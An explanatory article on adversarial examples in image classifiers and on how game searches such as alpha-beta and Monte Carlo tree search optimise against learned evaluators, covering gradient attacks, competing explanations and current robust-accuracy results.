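# Adversarial examples and what happens when search optimises against a neural network

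## What is an adversarial example, and how does a search use an evaluator?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has constructed to make a machine-learning model fail. In the best-known cases, an image classifier that labels almost every ordinary picture correctly gives a confident wrong label to a picture with changes too small for a person to notice. Search programs also look for unusual inputs. A chess program examines millions of positions and steers towards the ones its scoring function rates highest, and an engineer may ask a computer for the molecule or wing shape that a learned model scores best. A scorer that is right on nearly all natural inputs may therefore still be unsafe as the target of a large search.

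Suppose a scorer badly overrates one candidate in a million. Someone who submits a hundred candidates will almost certainly not find an overrated one, but a search through a billion will find about a thousand, and it returns the candidate with the highest score. How often this does harm depends on how the search uses the scores, and researchers disagree about how far the problem extends to more capable AI systems.

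### Average-case and worst-case loss

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters and usually written $\theta$. Programmers train it on examples instead of writing rules for recognising a bird or a winning position. Each example pairs an input $x$ with its correct answer $y$. The programmers also choose a loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$ that is large when the network's output is far from $y$. Training changes the parameters in many small steps. Each step uses the gradient, a list of slopes showing how the loss responds to a small change in each parameter, to move the parameters in a direction that lowers the loss.

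What training brings down is an average. If $\mathcal{D}$ stands for the distribution that the examples come from, the target is the expected loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set a second quantity beside this one. They let an adversary add a change $\delta$ to each input before the network receives it, and the adversary may pick any $\delta$ from an allowed set $\mathcal{S}$. For a single input the worst-case loss is then a maximum,

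$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,x+\delta,y),$$

and the worst-case counterpart of the training target is

$$\rho(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

There is still an average on the outside, over the pictures the adversary starts from. The maximum sits inside it.

The average loss and the maximum loss can be very different. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.01 on all but one of 10,000 variants of a picture, and a loss of 10 on the remaining one. The average is about 0.011, which is nearly perfect, but the maximum is 10. Ordinary training does little to fix the bad variant, because that variant adds only about 0.001 to the average and may never appear in the data. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) explains that defence is difficult because it requires good outputs for every possible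 input, whereas models work well on only a very small part of what they might encounter.

Average-case performance is how well a model does on inputs from its usual distribution, and worst-case performance is how well it does on the most damaging input in an allowed set. For classifiers, the common measure of worst-case performance is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack allowed.

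### The perturbation budget

The allowed set has to be small, because with no limit on $\delta$ an adversary could turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, and the classifier would be right to change its answer. Researchers therefore fix a perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$. Under the rule that Mądry and colleagues mostly study, no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. A typical budget for colour photographs is 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. An adversarial example in this strict sense is an input $x+\delta$, with $\delta$ inside the budget, that the model gets wrong although it gets $x$ right. The budget is a rough stand-in for the human judgement that the picture still shows the same thing, and Mądry and colleagues call for fuller notions of perceptual similarity.

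Outside image classification, the term is often used more loosely. A position in the board game Go or a paragraph of reasoning has no natural perturbation budget, so in those settings an adversarial example is an input that someone or something has selected because the model gets it wrong.

The name dates from 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported the effect in image classifiers. They turned the budget around and asked for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. For a classifier $f$, an image $x$ with $m$ pixel values and a target label $l$, the problem is to

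$$\text{minimise } \lVert r\rVert_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\;\; x+r\in[0,1]^m,$$

where the last condition keeps every pixel within its legal range. They solved it approximately with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation method. In the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018), the smallest average distortion for this attack is 0.062, on pixel values that run from 0 to 1. Random changes of a similar size rarely do the same damage, as Szegedy and colleagues noted, so a tester who sprinkles noise on pictures could easily conclude that the classifier is sound. It takes an optimiser to find the failures.

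Most later attacks use the gradient directly. Training asks how the loss changes with the parameters, and the same calculation can show how the loss changes with each pixel. An attacker holds the parameters fixed, moves the pixels a short way in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the picture back inside the budget if it has strayed out, and repeats. In the example that OpenAI reproduces, a faint pattern added to a photograph of a panda makes a classifier report a gibbon with high confidence. Some of these images survive ordinary handling: a smartphone photograph of a printed picture of a washer still came back with the label "safe". (The causes are a separate matter, and a disputed one.)

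### Minimax and alpha-beta search

Game programs are the clearest example of a search that relies on an evaluator. *Research & Re-search* (Plaat, 1996) starts with how human players choose a move. They consider a move, predict the reply and the answer to that reply, and choose the line that looks most promising. A game tree is a diagram of this process, in which the root is the current position, each branch is a legal move, and each node is the resulting position. One turn by one player is a ply. In chess the tree is far too large to follow to the end of the game, so the program stops at some depth and uses an evaluator to score the positions there, which are called leaves. In what follows, "evaluator" means any learned function that scores a position, plan, design or partial answer, although for decades chess programs used formulas that experts wrote and tuned by hand.

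Call the player at the root MAX, who wants a high score, and the opponent MIN, who wants a low one. The minimax value of a leaf is its score. At a node where MAX is to move, the value is the largest among the node's children, and where MIN is to move it is the smallest. Finin (2021), in *CMSC 471*, a set of university lecture slides, works through a two-ply tree with four leaves:

| MAX's move | Scores after MIN's two replies | Value of the move |
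|---|---|---|
| Left | 2, 7 | 2 |
| Right | 1, 8 | 1 |

If MAX moves right, MIN chooses next and will pick the 1 instead of the 8 that MAX wants. MAX therefore moves left, and the root has value 2.

Alpha-beta search computes the same value with less work. It carries two numbers down the tree. Alpha is the highest score that MAX can already guarantee, and beta is the lowest that MIN can. When beta falls to alpha or below, the search abandons the node it is working on. Here the search takes the left branch first, which sets alpha to 2. On the right, the first leaf is 1, so MIN can hold MAX to 1 or less there, while MAX can already get 2 on the left. The search never evaluates the leaf with the 8, because no value there could change the root's value of 2.

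The saving depends on order. If the search had met the 8 before the 1, or had looked at the right branch before the left, it would have needed all four leaves. With $b$ moves at every node and a depth of $d$ plies, the worst case is $b^d$ leaves, the same as plain minimax. If the best move always comes first, the count is

$$b^{\lceil d/2\rceil}+b^{\lfloor d/2\rfloor}-1,$$

where the brackets round $d/2$ up and down. The Chessprogramming wiki credits the result to Michael Levin in 1961, and Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994), in *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, credit the formula to Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore.

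Treating the search as a proof shows where the formula comes from. To show that the root is worth at least 2, the search needs one good move for MAX and every reply by MIN, which here means the leaves 2 and 7. To show that the root is worth at most 2, it needs every move by MAX and one good reply to each, which means the leaves 2 and 1. The leaf 2 belongs to both sets, so the formula subtracts one, and the total is $2+2-1=3$. In chess, with about 35 moves per position, a four-ply search has roughly 1.5 million leaves at worst and 2,449 at best. Good programs get fairly close to the best case. Plaat and colleagues measured this in three tournament programs, for chess, checkers and Othello. They found that when a node could be abandoned early, the first move tried was enough over 90 to 95% of the time at nodes with a deep search beneath them, and less often near the leaves.

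Modern alpha-beta programs use neural networks. The chess program Stockfish adopted a small, fast one in version 12, according to *Chess AI* (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, 2021). Stockfish's developers trained the network to predict what the older hand-written evaluation would return after a moderately deep search.

### Monte Carlo tree search

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, searches differently. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a network with two outputs for each position $s$. The policy head gives a probability $P(s,a)$ to each legal move $a$. The value head estimates the final result as a number $v$, where a loss is −1, a draw 0 and a win +1. Self-play games train the value head to predict who won and the policy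 head to predict which moves the search ended up favouring.

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) uses these outputs to grow a tree through repeated simulations. One simulation has four steps.

1. *Selection.* Starting from the root, the program follows moves down the existing tree until it reaches a position it has not yet expanded.
2. *Expansion.* It adds that position's legal moves to the tree, each with its probability from the policy head.
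3. *Evaluation.* The value head scores the new position.
4. *Backup.* The program returns along the path it took. It adds one visit to every move on the path and folds the new score into that move's running average, with the sign reversed at alternate plies because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

The rule for selection goes by the name PUCT, and Maharaj and colleagues give it in full. In a shorter notation that leaves out the position $s$, the program follows the move $a$ with the largest value of

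$$Q_a+C\,P_a\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+n_a}$$

Here $n_a$ is the number of visits to move $a$, $Q_a$ is the average score from those visits, $P_a$ is the policy head's probability for the move, and $n$ is the total number of visits to all the available moves. The factor $C=\log\left(1+\frac{1+N}{c_{\text{base}}}\right)+c_{\text{init}}$ controls how much the search explores. It grows slowly with $N$, the number of visits to the position, and the programmer sets the constants $c_{\text{base}}$ and $c_{\text{init}}$. The second term of the sum is a bonus that is large for a move with a high policy probability and few visits, and it shrinks as visits to that move accumulate.

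As an invented example, let $C$ be 1, and suppose move A has probability 0.6, 8 visits and an average of 0.10, while move B has probability 0.4, 2 visits and an average of 0.05. The totals are 0.31 for A and 0.47 for B, so the next simulation goes to B despite its lower average. If that simulation returns −0.25, B's average drops to −0.05 and its total to 0.28. A's total is now 0.32, so the next simulation goes to A.

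After the simulations, the program usually plays the move with the most visits at the root. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move during training. In match play against Stockfish, it examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Silver and colleagues attribute AlphaZero's strength to the network concentrating the search on promising lines.

MCTS averages values where alpha-beta takes an exact maximum or minimum. On Finin's tree, a single visit to each leaf would give both of MAX's moves an average of 4.5. Further simulations break the tie because selection at MIN's nodes favours moves that are good for MIN. Visits therefore concentrate on the leaves worth 2 and 1, and the averages fall towards the minimax values. It is hard to tell whether averaging also makes a search safer against a faulty evaluator.

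### Two maximisations

An attack on a classifier and a plan built on an evaluator now look rather alike. If $f_\theta(z)$ is the evaluator's score for a candidate $z$, and $\mathcal{Z}$ is the set of candidates within the planner's reach, the two problems are

$$\text{attacker: } \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\qquad\qquad \text{planner: } \max_{z\in\mathcal{Z}} f_\theta(z).$$

An adversarial attack and a game search both hold the network fixed and vary its input, whereas training holds the data fixed and varies the network's weights. Both select the input with the most extreme result, so good average performance on natural inputs doesn't guarantee that the network is accurate on the selected one. Attackers often follow gradients while a game search uses only the network's scores, but this is a difference of technique. Mądry and colleagues also consider attackers who have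 no gradient and can only query the classifier on inputs they choose.

The most important difference is that an attacker's objective includes the right answer, $y$, while a planner's does not. The attacker's objective grows as the network's output moves away from $y$, so the attacker is searching for error. The planner maximises the evaluator's score, which can be written as true quality plus an error, $f_\theta(z)=q(z)+e(z)$. The candidate it finds may be excellent, overrated, or some of both, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone. If the errors are small compared with the real differences in quality, the planner's choice will be close to the best available. An attacker could still succeed against the same evaluator, because the attacker needs only the error that remains.

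The sets of allowed inputs also differ. An attacker on images stays within $\varepsilon$ of a picture that the model already classifies correctly. A planner has no such limit and may reach inputs far from anything in the training data, but only those that legal moves, chemistry or physics permit, so many inputs that would fool the network may be out of its reach. In a two-player game, the opponent also makes some of the choices. At the opponent's turns, a minimax search takes the lowest available score, so it can be misled by positions that the evaluator rates far too low as well as by those it rates far too high.

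## Why can a tiny change fool a network that is almost always right?

Researchers disagree about why adversarial examples exist. An explanation must account for how a classifier can make very few errors on test pictures and still have an error close to nearly every one of them. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the errors might resemble the rational numbers, which take up no length on a number line although every stretch of the line contains some. Errors would then be extremely improbable but always nearby. Most later explanations hold that the errors fill broad regions instead of scattered points, but they differ on why those regions are so close to ordinary inputs.

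### Small effects that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, begin with the simplest kind of model, a linear score. It multiplies each input value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker may change every input value by at most $\varepsilon$. The most effective choice is to raise each input that has a positive weight and lower each input that has a negative one, always by the full $\varepsilon$. The score then moves by

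$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)=\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|.$$

Every term has the same sign, so nothing cancels. If coin flips decide the signs instead, most of the contributions do cancel, and the typical change is only $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum w_i^2}$. When all $n$ weights have the same size $m$, the aligned change moves the score by $\varepsilon m n$ and the random one by about $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$. The ratio is $\sqrt{n}$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so an aligned change has about 388 times the effect of a random one of the same size. (With unequal weights the ratio is smaller.)

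Suppose, for example, that every weight is 0.001 or −0.001 and $\varepsilon$ is 8/255, the usual limit. A change with random signs typically moves the score by 0.012, while one with aligned signs moves it by 4.7. If the score is the log-odds of "dog" against "cat" and the model starts with a 90% probability for "dog", the random change typically shifts that probability by no more than about a tenth of a percentage point, while the aligned change raises the probability of "cat" from 10% to 93%.

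Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that the common designs behave in fairly linear ways, because designers choose parts that make training easy. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input can then stand in for the weights. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step:

1. Run the network on the image $x$ and compute the loss $L(\theta,x,y)$ for the correct label $y$.
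2. Compute the slope of the loss with respect to every input value, with the parameters $\theta$ held fixed.
3. Move every input value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss: $x' = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$.

This attack raised the error rate of a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. A neural network for all ten digits got 89.4% of the altered images wrong. The changes were large, a quarter of the brightness range, but people could still read the digits. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, changes of about a fifth of the input values' standard deviation gave an error rate of 87%. Goodfellow and colleagues also trained digit networks on images with random noise of the same size, and the attack still fooled them 86 to 90% of the time. This is what the cancellation argument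 would lead us to expect, since noise that barely changes the score gives training little to correct.

Repeating the step gives a stronger attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues use to approximate the worst-case loss:

1. Start from the image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Take a smaller step of size $\alpha$ and pull the result back inside the budget: $x^{(t+1)}=\Pi\big(x^{(t)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{(t)},y))\big)$. Here $\Pi$ resets any input value that has strayed too far to the nearest permitted one.
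3. Repeat for tens or hundreds of steps, if necessary from several starting points, and keep the most damaging result.

The linear account also helps explain why adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image made to fool one network also fools another trained separately. If both networks roughly resemble the same linear classifier, changing an image in the same direction will make both less accurate. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples against a deep network and tested them on a shallow linear model. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time.

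If a network's score were exactly linear, one step would already be the best attack and PGD could not improve on it. In practice PGD succeeds more often, so the curvature of real networks matters. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests the assumption of linearity. Many networks are exactly linear within each of many small regions of input space, and the paper finds that the path from an image to its adversarial version crosses more of these regions than paths in random directions do. It concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. That seems right for strict linearity, but the one-step attack only needs the slopes in neighbouring regions to mostly agree.

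Adding up small effects explains why an aligned change does much more than a random one of the same size. But it does not show that an error is close enough to reach, because the score and the margin by which the model is right may also grow with the number of inputs.

### How far away is the nearest error?

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, estimate that distance using a more ordinary kind of error, the mistakes classifiers make on pictures with heavy random noise. Suppose we add Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation $s$ to every input value of a picture. Let the error set be all the inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and let $\mu$ be the probability that a noisy copy of the picture falls in this set.

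Suppose first that the edge of the error set is flat and lies at distance $d$ from the clean picture. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the edge matters. That part is a single bell-curve number with standard deviation $s$, however many inputs there are. A noisy copy is an error when this number exceeds $d$. If $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal number falls below $t$, then $\mu=1-\Phi(d/s)$, and so

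$$d=s\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu).$$

With $\mu=1\%$ the distance is $2.33s$. This doesn't depend on the number of inputs, $n$, but the length of the noise does. That length is about $s\sqrt{n}$, or $388s$ for the colour image above. So if one noisy copy in a hundred is an error, there is also an error about 167 times closer to the picture than a typical noisy copy.

Real error sets are not flat-edged. Here a classical theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, does the work. Among all sets with a given probability under the noise, the flat-edged one keeps the greatest distance from everything else. For any classifier whatever, as long as $\mu$ is below one half,

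$$\text{median distance from a noisy input to an error}\;\le\; s\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu).$$

The limit rises very slowly as errors become rarer. At an error rate of one in a million it is $4.75s$, only about twice the limit for a model with ten thousand times as many errors.

Ford and colleagues compared this limit with five image classifiers. They made 1,000 noisy copies of each test picture and used PGD to look for the error nearest to each copy. The distances were close to the limit, so the errors were about as far away as any model with those error rates could put them. For a picture of a panda, with noise at $s=0.08$, a classifier labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The flat-edge formula predicts that the nearest poodle error is 0.246 from the clean picture, and PGD found one at 0.189. The noise had a length of about 31. An attack allowed to produce any wrong label found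 an error at 0.024, which the classifier labelled "indri" (a kind of lemur).

The theorem applies to noisy inputs, but attackers usually start from clean ones. For a clean picture, the formula is exact only if the edge is flat. Ford and colleagues report an exception, a digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples. It resisted small attacks better than an ordinary network but did no better in noise. The account also takes the errors in noise as given. These errors are hard to remove. A network trained on noisy CIFAR-10 pictures reached 99.9% accuracy on its training set but 77.5% on new pictures with the same noise.

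### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

With photographs, it is hard to say which inputs count as natural. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, avoided this problem by inventing a task whose natural inputs are exactly defined. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the task is to identify which sphere the point is on. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones.

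They then ran PGD with a constraint that kept the point on its own sphere, so every candidate was a legitimate data point with the same correct label. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The attack found no errors when the task had fewer than 100 dimensions.

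Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit for the spheres that does not depend on the model. If a model misclassifies a fraction $\mu$ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)/\sqrt{n}$. For $n=500$, this limit is 0.10 at an error rate of 1% and still only 0.23 at one in ten million. Sixty trained networks, some simple and some with 29 million parameters, came close to the limit.

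A second network for the same task shows how a nearly perfect model can still be badly wrong. Its boundary is an ellipsoid with 500 axes, and the network is right everywhere if and only if all 500 coefficients lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million examples, well over half of the coefficients were outside that range, yet the estimated error rate was no higher than $10^{-11}$. A typical point's length is spread over all 500 axes, so the coefficients that are too large offset those that are too small. When a point lies mostly along one axis with a bad coefficient, the other coefficients can't offset the error. Gilmer and colleagues also started this network from correct coefficients and trained it further. The average loss fell, the worst-case loss rose, and after 1,000 steps the attack was finding errors.

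None of this makes adversarial examples inevitable. The ellipsoid network learned a perfect boundary when it had an unlimited supply of training points, and *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method for building a classifier that is nearly perfect on the spheres, even under attack, from a modest number of examples. The geometry shows only that if a classifier has even a small error rate on the spheres, almost every point is close to an error. The link between error rate and distance to errors is looser for real pictures. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error set that contained 1% of the data at an average distance of 6.59. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3, so the geometry of the digits would have allowed its errors to be five times as far away.

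Some theorists have nonetheless tried to prove that every classifier of high-dimensional images must be vulnerable. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) checked whether such proofs apply to actual pictures. The proofs assume that each class is spread fairly evenly through the space of possible images. In pictures of seeds, food and AI-generated scenes, the volume each class occupied shrank at least exponentially as the number of input values grew. When they put their measurements into one of the best-known bounds, the minimum probability of an adversarial example came out negative, so the bound guaranteed nothing.

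The same researchers then trained 192 networks on identical pictures at four resolutions, from 64 by 64 pixels to 400 by 400, and found that attacks became easier as the resolution rose. For one classifier of seed pictures, the mean squared change per input value that was enough to fool it 90% of the time fell about tenfold, from $1.74\times10^{-6}$ to $1.73\times10^{-7}$. But the largest pictures have 39 times as many values as the smallest, so the total length of the change roughly doubled while the change to each value shrank. This fits the idea that many small effects add up at least as well as the idea that errors move closer. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

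### Predictive patterns that people do not use

So far the errors have looked like defects in the network. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many of them come from patterns that really do predict the label. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, that is, if $\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]$ is clearly above zero. It is robustly useful if it still agrees when an attacker chooses the worst change within the budget:

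$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0.$$

A non-robust feature is useful on natural images but fails this stricter test. It might be a faint texture that tends to appear with cats and that a tiny change can erase or imitate. Ordinary training lowers the average loss, so it encourages the network to use any feature that helps, not specifically robust ones such as ears and tails.

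To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels looked wrong:

1. They took an ordinarily trained classifier and a set of training images.
2. For each image they picked a target class. In one version the choice was random, and in the other it was a fixed substitute for each true class, so that every dog might become a cat.
3. They added a small perturbation that made the classifier output the target class.
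4. They stored the altered image with the target as its label. To a person, the set is full of dogs labelled "cat".
5. They trained a new classifier on this set from scratch and tested it on unaltered images with their true labels.

If the perturbations were meaningless quirks of the original classifier, the new one should have learned nothing of use about real images. It learned a good deal:

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a subset of ImageNet |
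|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing gives 10% on CIFAR-10. The version with fixed targets is stronger evidence, although its scores are lower. In that version, everything a person can see in the training pictures points to the wrong answer, so a classifier that relied on visible shapes would call real dogs "cats". The trained classifier reached 43.7%, so it must have used the patterns in the perturbations, and those patterns must also occur in natural images.

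In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images so that they mainly contained the features used by an attack-resistant network. Ordinary training on these images produced a classifier with substantial resistance to attack. Their account also explains why adversarial examples made for one network can fool another, since separately trained networks can pick up the same faint patterns from similar data. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the network designs that had learned best from the mislabelled set.

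It is less certain how much this explains. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that a little of the accuracy with random targets may come from visible features that leaked into the perturbations. They also cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that fool a network, but a new network learns nothing from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of weights. Some adversarial examples therefore come from features and others from bugs, so the title of the 2019 paper is too strong.

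Others question what these non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small pieces of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than alien textures. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are as useful as ordinary features. If they were, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone, not only sort images into the classes of one dataset.

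Even with these doubts, the relabelling experiment points to a problem with testing. Non-robust features are good guides to the correct label on natural inputs, so a network that uses them will tend to do well on further test pictures from the same source.

### Crowded representations

Recent work looks inside the network for the cause. At each layer a network turns its input into a list of numbers, and researchers often treat a concept such as "wheel" or "fur" as a direction in the space of such lists. A network may have many more concepts to represent than it has dimensions. It can still fit them in if their directions are not at right angles to each other, an arrangement that goes by the name of superposition. The price is interference. If concept $i$ has direction $\mathbf{v}_i$, of length one, and strength $a_i$, the network's reading for concept $j$ is

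$$a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(\mathbf{v}_j\cdot\mathbf{v}_i).$$

If three concepts point 120 degrees apart in a plane, for instance, raising one by 1 lowers the readings of the other two by 0.5. On ordinary inputs, few concepts are active at once, so the total interference stays small. But an attacker can activate many concepts slightly, choosing each change to push the target's reading the same way. These small effects add up, just as they do with small changes to many pixels.

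Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in small networks that had to pass 100 features through 20 hidden units. They controlled how many features each network packed in by changing how often the features occurred. Networks that packed in more features were generally more vulnerable, and training on adversarial examples reduced the packing. They suspect that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples, but their evidence from a full-sized image network is weaker. Nobody knows how to adjust superposition in such a network, so they could only compare networks of different robustness and estimate the packing indirectly.

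Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used the directions in a network to predict which change to an input should do the most damage. They used an artificial task in which they could recompute the true class after any change to the input. The changes that PGD found matched the prediction closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. Attacks made for one network succeeded against another 98% of the time when the training data forced both into the same arrangement of directions, and 5% of the time when the data left the arrangement free.

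In real image classifiers, how closely the interference pattern matched the attacks depended on how much Stevinson and colleagues compressed the final layer. With two dimensions for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the pattern had a correlation of 0.89 with the structure of successful attacks, but with ten dimensions the correlation was only 0.16. Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, so interference between the classes in the final layer cannot be the whole cause. Stevinson and colleagues therefore claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

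### Classes that take in too much

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measure the set of inputs that a network accepts instead of the set it gets wrong. For a class such as "cat", this is every possible image to which the network gives a probability above 90% of being a cat. To sample this set, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network is confident. They then estimate how many independent directions the samples vary in. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the samples varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, while real photographs of one class varied in only about 10 to 20. Most of the images that the network confidently accepts look like static to a person.

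A set that extends in nearly every direction comes close to nearly every point, so any picture of a dog should have a "cat" nearby. Salvatore and colleagues checked this on 18 networks with different levels of robust accuracy. The more robust networks had classes with fewer dimensions, and those classes lay farther from random starting points. Even in the most robust networks, the classes had about 250 dimensions. In those networks, samples from a few of the smallest classes began to look like horses, dogs and deer.

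The correlation is clear, but the two measurements may not be independent. Every sample starts as random noise, which varies in all directions. If the network accepts something very close to the starting point, the sample will keep most of that variation, so a high dimension may partly reflect how close the set is. The comparison with people is also uneven, because a person would call drawings and noisy copies cats, as well as photographs. Still, the network confidently accepts images far beyond anything in its training data, which matters for a planner that searches for high scores because nothing keeps it close to a photograph.

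### Why good averages do not help

These explanations are compatible, and more than one probably applies to most networks. In each, the harmful effect becomes large only when something selects for it. On ordinary inputs the effect is small or absent, because random changes cancel, noise rarely points straight at the error set, faint patterns go with the right label, or few interfering concepts are active together.

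A low average loss therefore does not limit the worst-case loss, and errors can still lie close to ordinary inputs. On the spheres, errors were close to almost every point, but random testing would have missed them because finding a single error in the ellipsoid network takes at least 100 billion random draws on average. PGD, which follows the gradient, found errors in the network with two hidden layers within 1,000 steps.

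## How good is worst-case performance now?

In tests by Salvatore and colleagues, a standard CIFAR-10 network classified 94.78% of unaltered pictures correctly, but its accuracy fell to 0% under attack. Robust training methods have since raised accuracy under attack to about 75%, with some loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures.

The main record of progress is RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests its entries with the same standard set of attacks, AutoAttack. A picture counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly and none of AutoAttack's four attacks can change the answer. The score is therefore an upper limit, because a better attack might succeed where these four fail. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the leaderboard's entries with the best ordinary classifiers:

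| Test and budget | Best ordinary network, clean accuracy | Most robust network, clean accuracy | Most robust network, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 99.50% | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 96.08% | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 91.00% | 78.80% | 62.12% |

CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small pictures, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger photographs. The budget for ImageNet is half that for the two CIFAR datasets, so robust accuracy on ImageNet is not directly comparable with theirs. On CIFAR-10, the attacks can still change the most robust network's answer on about a fifth of the pictures it gets right.

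In 2019, a strong CIFAR-10 model in the RobustBench library scored 59.53%. By 2023 the record was about 71%. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) raised it to 73.71%, and the 75.28% entry followed later that year. Progress seems to have slowed since then. The leaderboard had no entry newer than 2024 when Bunzel examined it in July 2026. The best results in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) are 72.03% on CIFAR-10 and 56.42% on ImageNet.

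### Training on attacked images

The leading entries all rely on adversarial training, which uses the worst-case loss $\rho(\theta)$ introduced earlier as its training target. This is a min-max problem, because training looks for the parameters that minimise a loss which an attacker has maximised. The training program handles it with two nested loops:

1. *Inner loop.* The program holds the network's parameters fixed and attacks each training image, typically with ten steps of PGD, the gradient attack described earlier. For a budget of 8/255, each step usually moves a pixel value by 2/255.
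2. *Outer loop.* The program holds the attacked images fixed, keeps their original labels, and changes the parameters to lower the loss on them. It then attacks the next batch of images using the updated network.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that the inner loop makes an adversarial training step take nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that PGD, the search used in the loop, may miss the worst change, so training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss and guarantees nothing about the worst-case loss itself.

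Adversarial training can fail completely when it uses a one-step attack to save computation. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) compares several versions of this method. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the simplest version produced a network with 84.89% clean accuracy and 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack. The network had learned to withstand the one-step attack without becoming robust to stronger ones. Starting the single step from a random point raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 35.77%, but at a budget of 12/255 that version also scored zero.

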